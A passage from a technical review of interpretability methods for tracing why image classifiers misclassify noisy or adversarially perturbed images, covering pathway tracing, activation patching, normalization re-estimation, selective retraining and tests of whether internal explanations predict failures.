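In a layer where the pathways separate, the analyst looks for a feature map that responds strongly to the clean image but not to the attacked one. AEVis then searches again, this time for the fewest earlier maps that preserve this map's activation rather than the final prediction. The analyst can repeat this search to work back through the network.

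Preserving the whole map gave poor results because strong responses to irrelevant parts of the image dominated the search. In one example, the relevant earlier map ranked third, behind two irrelevant ones, but ranked first when the search covered only the units over the region of interest.

When the classifier misses a feature in the attacked image, such as ears, the map that detects it stays at zero. The search then has no activation to preserve, so removing every earlier map would satisfy it. The trace therefore has to start from the clean image, where the map responds, and then compare the earlier maps it finds across the two images.

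### A panda labelled as a monkey

In the main case, one of the two experts examined a panda photograph that a ResNet-101 labelled "guenon", a kind of monkey, after an attack. The expert looked at a layer where the gap between the clean and attacked pathways had become large. The feature map with the biggest difference in that layer detects black, rounded patches such as a panda's ear. It responded to the ear in the clean image but not in the attacked one.

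The expert traced the units over the ear back to the layer where the pathways had begun to separate. The largest contributor there was a map that detects boundaries between black and white, which had also failed to respond to the attacked image. Traces from two deeper layers led to the same map. The expert concluded that the classifier missed the ear, and so lost the panda label, because it had failed to detect the boundary.

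To explain the monkey label, the expert worked backward from the layer where the attacked panda's pathway merges with the monkey's. The map that contributed most at that layer detects monkeys, and it responded to the top right corner of the panda photograph. Its response came mainly from an earlier map that detects monkey faces. The corner contains a dark strip between two lighter patches, which looks a little like a monkey's nose and cheeks.

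However, the face map had not responded to the same strip in the clean photograph. In an earlier layer, a map for animal eyes responded to a small spot that the perturbation seemed to have added. According to the expert, the false eye and the strip together looked enough like a face to activate the face map.

In the 2018 analysis of the same photograph, the trace stopped at the missed ear. The 2020 trace continued back to the missed boundary and could have gone on to the changed pixels. Which map counts as the root cause therefore depends partly on where the analyst stops.

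The explanation also applies to only one network. VGG-16 labelled the same attacked panda as a beagle, and the other expert found that a map for a beagle's black nose had responded to the panda's black ear. There was no clear point where the pathways merged. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low confidence, since it gave "beagle" a probability of only 0.46 for the panda but at least 0.75 for real beagles.

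In the second case, the ResNet-101 labelled a cannon as a racket. A map that detects wheels did not activate, apparently because the perturbation had blurred the wheel's shafts. Streaks on the ground activated a map for netting, and the gun mount activated one for the throat of a racket.

### How often the pattern appears

Cao and colleagues also measured how often pathways diverge and merge in this way. They attacked ten images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and compared each misclassified image with 20 ordinary photographs of the class that the network had wrongly chosen. In each layer they computed

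difference = distance(attacked, source) − distance(attacked, target)

where the distances are between lists of gates. They counted a pattern only if the difference rose at every one of the last eight layers and was highest at the final one. The score is the average number of patterns among the target photographs whose pathways were most similar to the attacked image's, so it can be at most 1 for the closest target and 5 for the closest five.

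| Targets compared | Distillation-guided routing | AEVis | AEVis, share of pairs with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 1 | 0.011 | 0.042 | 4.2% |
| Closest 3 | 0.064 | 0.123 | 4.1% |
| Closest 5 | 0.123 | 0.209 | 4.2% |

AEVis found the pattern more often than the earlier method, but in only about one pair in 24. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because eight rises in a row would occur 0.4% of the time if the difference were equally likely to rise or fall at each layer. The rule is strict, since one small dip disqualifies a pair. The number of feature maps varies between layers in a ResNet-101, and this could cause such dips by itself because the formula doesn't adjust for it.

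Even so, the divergence and merging in the panda case is not typical. For all attacked pandas, the score for the closest target was 0.061. Surprisingly, the closest target also showed the pattern no more often than the others. It should have shown it most often if similar pathways meant that two images had reached the same label by the same route.

### Why the panda explanation remains unproven

Nobody knows a network's true pathways, so Cao and colleagues judged their method by how often it found the expected pattern. This assumes the pattern is real, because a method that created the pattern artificially would score just as well.

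The pulling term may produce merging near the output simply because the attacked image and the target photograph share a label. Near the output, both predictions depend on feature maps that support that label, so the search can select the same maps for both images with little effect on either prediction. The clean source image depends on maps for a different class. Distillation-guided routing has no pulling term and found fewer patterns, but we would expect that whether the term removes randomness or creates merging. Repeating the test with several values of γ would help to separate these explanations, as would comparing pairs of clean images that share a label.

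A method without a pulling term gave a quite different result. In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) traced the influence of individual pixels through a VGG-16 without learning any gates. They summarised each image with 5,696 numbers, one for each feature map in the network, giving the share of the image's area that mainly feeds that map. By this measure, the attack moved CIFAR images further from ordinary images of the target class.

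This isn't a clean refutation, because the summary combines 18 layers, and differences in early layers could hide merging in the last few. The method also adds 1 to every filter weight, and trained weights are usually much smaller than 1, so the result probably depends more on which units are active than on what the filters have learned. Still, the result shows that whether a study finds merging can depend on how it defines a pathway.

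The panda and cannon explanations also rest on one expert's reading of two images. The expert had helped set the requirements for AEVis and had already studied both images with the 2018 version. It is easy to see a monkey's nose in a dark strip after learning that the network predicted "monkey". A second analyst who didn't know the predicted label might have described those feature maps differently.

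Most importantly, neither AEVis paper reports altering the suspected units to test the explanation. The gates do switch feature maps off, but that shows only that the remaining maps are enough to produce the prediction. If the missed boundary caused the error, restoring the boundary map's clean activations in the attacked image should bring back the response to the ear and raise the margin.

### Pathways through inactive units

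A more general objection applies to any search for the fewest units that preserve a prediction. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that removing some units can switch on others that were inactive for the original image. The smallest set may then rely on a computation that the network never performed on that image.

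In a small example, an image gives four units the activations a = 3 and b₁ = b₂ = b₃ = 1. They feed one more unit and the logit:

u = ReLU(a − 2(b₁ + b₂ + b₃))

logit = 2u + 2(b₁ + b₂ + b₃)

| Units kept | u | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 6 |
| b₁, b₂ and b₃ | removed | 6 |
| a and u | 3 | 6 |

On the real image, u is off and the three b units produce the whole logit. They also keep u at zero, so when they are removed, a switches u on and the logit is again 6. A search for the fewest units would choose a and u over the three b units, although neither a nor u contributed to the original prediction.

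To show how many originally inactive units pruning can keep, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately misleading algorithm. It repeatedly removes the active unit with the least effect on the output and never removes an inactive one. They used it to reduce VGG-16 to 10% of its units on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. About 69% of the remaining units had been inactive on the original image.

The algorithm was built to find such pathways, so that number shows only that they can satisfy the search. For distillation-guided routing, the share was about 8% when every gate started at 1, as in the original method. It was higher when the gates started at random values, because the search then moved further from the units the image had activated. An analyst who uses gates should therefore start them at 1 and count the inactive units in the result. Khakzar and colleagues did not test AEVis, which keeps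 or removes whole feature maps, so its share could differ.

*NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) raises the related concern that a pathway from a distilled model may not preserve the mechanism behind the original network's prediction. It is much easier for a distilled model to match the original network's output than to match the steps that led to it.

### Choosing units by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues instead leave the network intact and rank its units by their contribution to the output. They estimate the effect of removing a unit as

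contribution = |activation × gradient of the output|

or use integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Either way, an inactive unit scores zero and cannot enter the pathway. In the example above, each b unit has a contribution of 2, while a and u both have 0, so the method selects the units that produced the logit.

One test of the pathways was to generate an image that maximised the output using only a pathway's units. For a photograph of figs, contribution-based pathways with 2% of the units produced an image of figs. Most gate-based and pruned pathways produced something like noise, but gate-based pathways whose gates started at 1 also recovered features of the photograph.

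They also turned each pathway into a pixel map by holding all other units at their original values and taking the gradient. The maps changed when they randomised the network's weights, as they should. In a second test, they removed the least important pixels and measured how much the output changed. In a third, they removed the most important pixels, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. A smaller change in output and a lower accuracy indicate better maps.

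| Map | Least important pixels removed, ImageNet | Most important removed, retrained on CIFAR-10 | Most important removed, retrained on bird photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Contribution-based pathway | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |

The pathway maps were clearly better than integrated gradients on pixels but about equal to Grad-CAM, which doesn't use a pathway. The tests therefore confirm that the selected units relate to important pixels, but they don't show that the network computes mainly through those units. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports a more direct test, which removes channels (feature maps) from a ResNet-50. The network lost its ability to recognise a class after fewer removals when the channels were chosen by contribution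 than when they were chosen by activation.

Excluding inactive units is a serious drawback when tracing noise failures, because the failure may be that a unit did not activate. On the attacked panda image, the ear detector did not respond, so its contribution to the prediction is zero and a contribution-based pathway would omit it. The analyst also has to extract a pathway from the clean image and look for units that are missing from the attacked image's pathway. Using the clean activations as the baseline, instead of zero, would also attribute to the ear detector its share of the lost margin.

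### Units that respond to noise and units that matter

Another way to pick units is to look for those that respond specifically to the noise. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) tests this with speckle, a grainy disturbance in radar images that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a random factor. Singh and Krishna studied SARMAE, a transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of a radar scene. They restored units to their clean activations and measured how much of the reconstruction quality lost to speckle this recovered.

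They found 36 units that responded more to speckle than to similar patterns. Restoring these units made the reconstruction slightly worse (−2.5% of the loss recovered). They then ranked the 3,072 units in one early layer by each unit's deviation times the gradient of the reconstruction score, and chose the top 64. Restoring these 64 recovered 44.1% of the loss on new scenes.

In a separate comparison, 64 units chosen this way recovered 44.7%, the 64 that speckle changed most recovered 29.1%, and random sets recovered at most 5.1%. The size of the change is some guide to a unit's importance, but the unit's preference for noise is a poor guide. Clean activations from a different scene made the reconstruction worse, so the 64 units evidently carry information about the particular scene and do not just filter noise in general.

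The same units do not necessarily matter for classification. When Singh and Krishna used the model to classify land cover, restoring the 64 units brought no clear gain, and only restoring the whole layer did. To explain a wrong label, an analyst has to rank the units by their effect on the margin.

### Following connections instead of units

A list of units does not show which ones pass information to each other, so *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) selects connections between the parts of a vision transformer. It calls this set of connections a circuit, the usual word in recent research for a small part of a network that performs one task.

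One method finds the circuit for a class using 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly and a copy of each with the object painted out. It goes through the connections one at a time, replacing what each carries for the original photograph with what it carries for the copy. If the logits hardly change, that connection is left out of the circuit. Even with fewer than 10% of the connections, circuits kept almost all of the network's accuracy on the class.

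Their most relevant experiment concerns typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture makes a CLIP model choose the class that the word names. They compared pictures with and without the word to find the connections that carried its effect, then weakened the part of the signal associated with the attack. The method could be adapted to noise and corruptions, although a typographic attack is neither in the usual sense.

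| Attack | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large text | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Small text | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Text in a border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so the choice of connections mattered. This is stronger evidence than the panda case, because Żukowska and colleagues changed the suspected cause and the errors became rarer. But with large text, accuracy on the attacked pictures rose only from 34.7% to 50.0%, compared with 57.0% on clean ones, so the text did some damage that the circuit did not capture or the intervention did not undo.

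### Whether the same pathway comes back

Circuits for one class also varied between runs on different photographs. Żukowska and colleagues measured their overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit, and got values of 0.6 to 0.8. At those values, two circuits of 1,000 connections each share about 750 to 890. The researchers think that the network has several routes to the same answer, much like the duplicate deer detectors in the AEVis study. If so, removing one route may have little effect even when the network normally uses it.

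Another possible reason is that the network really does process images of one class in different ways. Vu and colleagues give the example of a network that labels both a single goldfish and a shoal "goldfish". Their method, NeuCEPT, selects the units in each layer that carry the most information about the output and then groups a class's images by those units' activations. An analyst could use the same idea to check whether a network fails on a set of noisy panda images in one way or several.

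They also found a way to test such a method without knowing a network's true pathways. They trained a network to recognise the ten digits, then retrained it to classify them only as "odd" or "even", expecting it to keep grouping images by digit internally. NeuCEPT recovered the grouping. The test depends on that expectation, which could be wrong because retraining could have replaced the old mechanism. It is still more informative than checking whether a method finds a pattern its designers expect.

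For noise analysis, the most worrying instability is when a circuit stops matching the network after a slight change to the image. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked for this in small networks, using software that can prove a property for every image in a neighbourhood. They required each circuit's logits to stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's for all of those images. Of the circuits found by testing sample images, only 46.5% met this requirement on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on traffic signs.

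Their own method builds the proof into the search, so all its circuits meet the requirement. On CIFAR-10, these circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters instead of 16.5, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second. The low percentages mean that an analyst can't assume a pathway found on the clean photograph still describes the network on a noisy copy. They don't show that most circuits fail under ordinary noise, because the requirement covers the worst image in the neighbourhood, which random noise might seldom produce.

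Hadad and colleagues also show that "smallest" can have several meanings. A search that removes one unit at a time may stop at three units because removing any one of them changes the output, even though removing two together would not. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that all three are necessary.

Changing the sample of images can affect the result even more than changing the search. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing a few images with equivalent ones can produce an entirely different circuit. The paper therefore repeats the search on many randomly reduced versions of the image set and keeps only the components whose place in the circuit is provably stable. For a single photograph, a version that needs less computation is to extract pathways from 20 noisy copies that the network misclassifies and 20 equally noisy copies that it classifies correctly. The best candidates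 for restoring to their clean activations are feature maps that drop out of the pathways for most of the misclassified copies but few of the correctly classified ones.

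## Testing a suspected cause by changing it

Comparing the pathways of many noisy copies narrows the possible causes to a few, which the analyst can then test by changing them. The change can be as small as editing one activation in one run or as large as training a new network.

### Restoring clean activations

Activation restoring, which most papers call activation patching, copies part of the clean run into the noisy one. The analyst runs the clean image, saves the suspect's activations and then starts the noisy run. When the computation reaches the suspect, the program replaces its noisy activations with the saved ones, and the later layers carry on from there. The result is

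share recovered = (margin after restoring − noisy margin) / (clean margin − noisy margin)

In the earlier network with two hidden units, the margin was 2h₁ − 3h₂ and noise lowered it by 1.7:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Margin | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | |
| Noisy | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0% |
| Noisy, h₁ restored | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 82% |
| Noisy, h₂ restored | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 18% |

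Restoring h₁ corrects the prediction, while restoring h₂ does not. But the margin was only 0.7 below zero, so any change that recovered more than 41% of the lost margin would have corrected the label. A corrected label therefore doesn't prove that the analyst has found the whole cause, and the share of the lost margin recovered is worth reporting too.

The share of lost margin recovered becomes erratic when the noise removed little margin. If the loss was 0.05, a trivial change of 0.1 counts as 200%. Over several images, it is safer to divide the total margin recovered by the total margin lost than to average the shares. The clean and noisy activations also have to match position by position. They do under Gaussian noise, which leaves a panda's ear where it was. An elastic distortion moves the ear, so the restored activations would put it in the wrong place.

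### Why restoring a whole layer locates nothing

In a sequential network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. If the analyst restores all the activations in any one layer, every later layer receives the same input as in the clean run, and the margin returns to its clean value. Restoring all the pixels has the same effect, since that amounts to running the clean image. Because the result is the same at every layer, the test can't locate the cause of a wrong prediction, but it is a good check of the code. If the margin doesn't recover by exactly 100%, the program is restoring the wrong numbers or missing some.

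To locate a cause, the analyst has to restore only part of a layer, such as one channel, one grid position or one branch. In a ResNet, restoring just the output of a block's own layers leaves the noise in the shortcut, so the share recovered can differ from block to block. A transformer layer has similar branches.

Even recovering a high share of the margin doesn't show where the damage began. Restoring the ear detector in the attacked panda image might recover most of the margin even if the failure began in the earlier map that detects black and white boundaries. If restoring that boundary map also recovers the margin, the analyst can restore it again while holding the ear detector at its noisy value. If the recovery then disappears, the boundary map affects the margin through the ear detector.

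In the two-unit network, restoring the pixel x₂ brings the margin back to 1.0, a full recovery. If h₂ is held at its noisy value while x₂ is restored, the recovery is 47%. If h₁ is held at its noisy value instead, it is 53%. The noise on x₂ therefore did about half of its damage through h₂. Restoring h₂ directly recovers only 18%, because the noise on x₁ had partly cancelled that damage.

### The reverse test, and shares that do not add up

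The reverse test copies noisy activations into the clean run and measures how much of the loss they reproduce. It shows whether a change does harm without the other noise, whereas restoring clean activations in the noisy run shows whether the error depends on that change when the other noise is present.

For h₁ and h₂ the two tests agree, because the margin is a plain weighted sum of the two units. For the pixels they do not:

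| | Clean value into noisy image: margin | Share recovered | Noisy value into clean image: margin | Share of loss reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1.0 | −18% | 1.0 | 0% |
| x₂ | 1.0 | 100% | −1.0 | 118% |

Restoring x₁ makes the noisy image's prediction worse, so the noise in x₁ was helping that prediction. Adding the same noise to the clean image makes no difference, because its effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel. Both results are correct, since the effect of the noise in x₁ depends on the rest of the image. The pixels' shares add up to 82% in one direction and 118% in the other because whether h₂ is active depends on both pixels.

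Discrepancies are larger when units can substitute for each other or depend on each other. Suppose noise turns off two units, a and b, which feed a later unit that alone determines the margin.

| | Restore a | Restore b | Restore both | Noisy a into clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later unit needs both | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Either one is enough | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

An analyst who restored one unit at a time would wrongly rule out both units in the first row and find two complete explanations for one error in the second. Cao and colleagues found two interchangeable detectors of a deer's head in a small network, so the second case is likely in practice. Testing units in pairs reveals both cases, but a layer of 2,048 channels has about two million pairs, so this is practical only for a short list of units.

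Any comparison also needs a control, because restoring more units usually recovers more. Singh and Krishna therefore compared their 64 units with random sets of the same size. The analyst should also confirm the result on noise draws that weren't used to choose the suspects. If the effect holds, it shows that the units matter for those images in that network. The same method can't repair a classifier in use, because there is no clean copy to restore from.

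### Switching units off

An analyst can switch a unit off without a clean copy of the image, by setting its activation to zero. This removes the unit's whole effect on the margin, whereas restoring its clean activation removes only the change caused by noise. In the noisy run of the two-unit network, setting h₂ to zero raises the margin from −0.7 to 0.2 and corrects the prediction, but restoring h₂ raises it only to −0.4. Most of h₂'s negative effect on the noisy margin was already present in the clean run. An error that disappears when a unit is switched off is therefore weak evidence that noise damaged the unit.

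In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues used the method to sort a network's units by their effect on each class. They cut a unit's outgoing connections, recorded the change in the class's score over many images and tested whether the change was significant at the 5% level. They call a unit critical if the score fell and harmful if it rose. They started at the output and worked back one layer at a time, cutting only the connections that led to critical units in the next layer.

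They then masked the critical units in four ImageNet networks and measured accuracy on ten classes. Accuracy fell drastically when they masked fewer than 20% of these units. Even masking half of them removed at most 3.8% of a network's units, so a small part of each network was essential to recognising a class. The result would be more convincing if they had compared it with masking the same number of random units from the same layers.

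Ahmad and colleagues also propose switching off harmful units as a quick repair and report that this improved predictions. However, they tested it on ordinary images, and a unit that harms predictions for a class on those images may be useful under fog. The significance test is also lenient, since about 100 of 2,048 channels with no average effect would pass at the 5% level by chance.

Switching a unit off by setting its activation to zero can make later layers respond unpredictably. A unit whose activation is usually near 5, for example, may never be zero on a real photograph. Because of this kind of disruption, *Suppress and Diversify* trained new linear classifiers after zeroing half of a stage. Replacing the activation with its average over clean images is less disruptive, but it may still create a combination of activations that no photograph produces. Switching a unit off can show that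 the intact network relies on it, but not that a network trained without it would do worse.

### Re-estimating normalization statistics

Some damage affects whole feature maps in the same way on every image, and it can be corrected without finding individual units. Most convolutional networks use batch normalization, which subtracts a mean from each feature map and divides by a standard deviation, so that later layers receive activations on the scale they were trained on. The network stores these statistics during training and reuses them afterwards.

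Suppose a map's activations have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a loss of contrast halves both. Normalizing with the stored statistics then gives values with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If these values are roughly normally distributed and go straight into a ReLU, only about 2% are positive and pass through, compared with half for clean images. Computing the mean and standard deviation from the low-contrast images instead restores the normalized values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

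In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested a suspected cause of wrong predictions on ImageNet-C by changing it. They needed no labels and left the weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images.

| Network | Stored statistics | Re-estimated from 8 images | Re-estimated from thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
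| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 48.6% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 48.3% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 62.2% | 64.5% |

The ordinary network's mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 62.2. Statistics from very few images are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blended them with the stored ones:

mean used = (N × stored mean + n × new mean) / (N + n)

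Here n is the number of new images and N sets how much weight the stored mean gets. With N = 16, a single new image gets a weight of only 1/17, but using it still lowered the error to 71.4. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found that re-estimating the statistics significantly improves robustness.

Re-estimation leaves the weights unchanged, so it gives a fairly clean estimate of how much damage comes from shifted means and spreads. Corruption had lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by roughly 37 points, and re-estimation recovered 11.5 of them, or 31%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that such shifts can "mostly" explain the loss, a stronger claim than this figure supports. They also found that the size of the shift correlates with the error rate. This correlation remained after re-estimation, so the size of the shift seems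 to correlate with other damage too.

When they shuffled all the corruptions and severities together as a control, new statistics lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%, which supports their explanation that the benefit comes from matching the statistics to one particular corruption. Batch normalization itself doesn't seem to be the cause. ResNet-50s without it had corruption errors of about 72, which is better than the ordinary network with stored statistics but much worse than that network with new ones.

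The shift is not a universal cause either. Re-estimation slightly increased the corruption error of a large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, which rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Most vision transformers normalise each image using its own activations, so they have no stored statistics to replace.

An analyst can apply this to one misclassified grainy photograph by re-estimating the statistics from other photographs with the same grain, then checking whether the misclassified photograph's margin recovers. Changing the statistics one layer at a time would also help locate the problem.

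### Retraining one block at a time

Retraining part of a network and freezing the rest shows where new weights can compensate for a corruption. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10. They then retrained one of its three blocks, its last layer or the whole network on a small set of labelled images that all had the same type of corruption. Retraining only the first block gave accuracy almost 3 percentage points higher, on average, than retraining the whole network.

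In some of their other experiments, the researchers knew what had changed. Retraining the last layer worked best when they renumbered the labels, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on, while retraining a middle block worked best when the images showed new kinds of a familiar class, such as different vegetables. The best place to retrain therefore matched the kind of change, at least for changes as simple as these.

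A transformer gave similar results on two collections of real images. On tissue slides from different hospitals, which differ in lighting, retraining only the first layer reached 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for the whole network and 90.1% for the last layer. On satellite photographs from other regions and years, retraining the last three layers worked best, reaching 44.9%, while retraining only the first layer hardly helped.

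Early blocks may also have an advantage unrelated to where the damage is, because they usually contain far fewer weights than late ones and so are less likely to overfit a small training set. Lee and colleagues found that the first block's lead over full retraining shrank as they added images, and they say that retraining more layers will be better when data are plentiful. Retraining the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the lead comes only from retraining fewer weights.

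They also adapted networks without labels by adjusting the weights to make predictions more confident on altered copies of each test image. In one version they reset the weights to their original values after every image, and in the other they kept the changes.

| What adapts | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, kept | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
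| Whole network | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First two layers (CIFAR) or first block (ImageNet) | 69.0% | 75.5% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Adapting the early layers works best only when the changes accumulate from image to image. When the network is reset after each image, adapting the whole network works better on both datasets. Part of the early layers' success without resets must come from limiting how far the network can drift, as the collapse to 1.8% suggests. The best block to retrain therefore depends on the repair method as well as the failure, and the error may have arisen in a different block from the one that compensates well for it.

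### When the most disturbed layer is the wrong one to repair

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying the layer responsible for an error. They tested language models on school mathematics problems with typos, scanning errors and similar disturbances in the text. They measured how far each layer's activations moved, how many failed problems the model solved when they restored that layer's activations, and how much accuracy changed when they trained an adapter (a small add-on) in a group of neighbouring layers. The results may not carry over to images.

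The three measures peaked at different layers. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoring tended to help least at the layers whose activations moved most, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. The Phi-3.5 result is also puzzling because, according to the study, that model's activations moved most in early layers, which is also where restoring worked best.

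Restoring a whole layer was informative here because these models write their answers word by word. Each new word draws on what every layer stored about the problem, and restoring one layer leaves the noisy information in the layers before it. This may partly explain why restoring late layers did less. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, restoring layers in the first third fixed 73.1% of failures, compared with 42.3% for the last third. Even the controls were far from ideal, since restoring every layer fixed only 85.0% of failures and inserting random activations fixed 20.5%.

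The adapters hardly repaired anything. These are the changes in accuracy on disturbed problems, in percentage points:

| Model | Earliest layers | Worst group of layers | Deepest layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −7.8 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues explain that restoring inserts the exact clean activations for one problem, while an adapter has to learn one correction for all inputs and disturbs all the layers after it. They confirmed that adapters in earlier layers changed the processing of clean text more. But the earliest adapters didn't lower accuracy the most, so this disturbance can't be the full explanation.

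They also say the layers picked out by the diagnostic tests were the worst places for an adapter. The results fit that claim for Llama-3, but in Phi-3.5 restoring worked best in layers 1 to 8, while the worst adapters were in a later group. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring was too unreliable to count, though a separate measure based on the weights had picked out the worst group. On multiple-choice questions, which are closer to image classification because the answer is a single choice, the harm nearly vanished. The only reliable effect was a loss of 1.8 points in one group of layers.

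A layer where restoring clean activations works well may be a poor place for a learned repair. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, got gains from early blocks, so an analyst has to test a repair on the classifier in question, including on its clean images.

### Changing the architecture and the training

If the suspected cause is the architecture or the training, the analyst has to train new networks that differ in that respect. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, did this for top-down feedback connections, which send signals from later layers back to earlier ones and are common in the brain but rare in image classifiers. The study appeared in *Patterns* in October 2026. In the press release, idw's *Brain research* (2026), Greco says the team had expected feedback alone to be enough.

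One experiment used small networks trained on CIFAR-10, half of which had a connection from the last of three convolutional layers back to the first. Within each half, some networks were trained with dropout, which turns off a random half of the units at each training step, and some without it. Each of the four combinations had ten separately trained networks, so the result did not depend on one lucky starting point. Every network processed an image in ten steps and gave an answer at each step.

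Under Gaussian noise, feedback made networks without dropout less accurate. It made networks with dropout more accurate, and the networks with both were the most accurate. The effect of each depends on whether the other is present, so an analyst can't simply add their separate effects. The same difficulty arises with units that depend on each other. Under adversarial perturbations, the combination again did best, but feedback also helped somewhat without dropout when the perturbations were strong.

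An earlier study, *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021), seems to disagree. It found that removing feedback from a network that had already learned to use it reduced accuracy under strong noise. Both results can be right, because removing a connection from a trained network shows that the network relies on it, but when a network is trained without the connection, its other layers can learn to compensate. Training without feedback is the relevant experiment for deciding whether to build it into a new classifier.

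The comparison was careful but could not hold everything constant. Greco and colleagues matched the total number of weights at about 1.6 million, so the networks without feedback had more feature maps per layer. They also drew fresh Gaussian noise at each of the ten steps, so a network could partly average out the noise across steps, which it could not do with a single grainy photograph.

*Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026) describes a control in the published version that narrows the finding. When the researchers replaced dropout with Gaussian noise on the activations, the networks were less robust and feedback brought no advantage. The evidence supports a benefit only from dropout, though the press release credits randomness in general. Maier also notes that the networks were only about 70% accurate on clean images and that the attacks were weak because the researchers computed them on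 a different network.

In the networks with both feedback and dropout, activations varied along fewer independent directions. Greco and colleagues suggest that this compactness stabilises the predictions, but the experiment did not vary compactness independently of feedback and dropout, so it could be a by-product of the same training. Testing their suggestion would require making activations more compact by some other means and checking whether robustness improves.

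## Whether internal explanations predict robustness failures

An intervention can show what caused an error in the images and network the analyst tested. A correct explanation should also help predict new errors. This is harder to show because simple measurements, such as the classifier's confidence, already predict many errors, and an explanation is useful for prediction only if it improves on those measurements.

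### What makes a fair test

To show that an internal explanation predicts failures, an analyst has to make the prediction before seeing the failures. Suppose an analyst examines 50 misclassified images, notices that one feature map is weak in most of them, and reports that a weak response predicts errors. So far the analyst has only described those 50 images. To test the claim, the analyst has to fix the measure and its threshold and then apply them to new photographs. If the claim is about which networks are robust, the analyst has to test it on new networks.

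A forecast can use only information available when it is made. Layer deviation compares a noisy image with its clean copy, but a camera in fog doesn't supply a clean copy, and an analyst who has one can check whether the two predicted labels differ. Computing the margin also requires missing information, the correct label, so the usual substitute is the gap between the two highest logits.

A forecast based on internal explanations also has to beat simple baselines. The obvious baseline for a network is its accuracy on clean images, and for a corruption it is severity. For example, the clusters that *HOLE* tracks broke up as accuracy fell, but severity alone would have predicted much of that drop. For a single image, the obvious baseline is confidence, the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Another option is to add noise to the image a few times and see how the classifier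 responds. Wei and colleagues found more failures on recaptured photographs that way than by using confidence on the clean image.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates right predictions from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a classifier gets three noisy images right, with confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.40. The right prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, all except 0.60 against 0.70, so the AUROC of confidence is 5/6, or about 0.83. A random score would have an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

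An internal score could do worse than this on its own and still be useful if it corrects the one pair that confidence ranks in the wrong order. A good comparison therefore reports the AUROC of the internal score, of confidence, and of the two combined.

Comparisons between networks mostly use Spearman's rank correlation, which asks whether two measures put the networks in the same order. If d is the difference between a network's two ranks and n is the number of networks, then without ties

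r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. This example uses five of the ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, with accuracy on ImageNet-C averaged over 19 corruptions.

| Training | Shape bias | Rank | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe | 0.17 | 1 | 50.0% | 3 | 4 |
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 2 | 41.1% | 2 | 0 |
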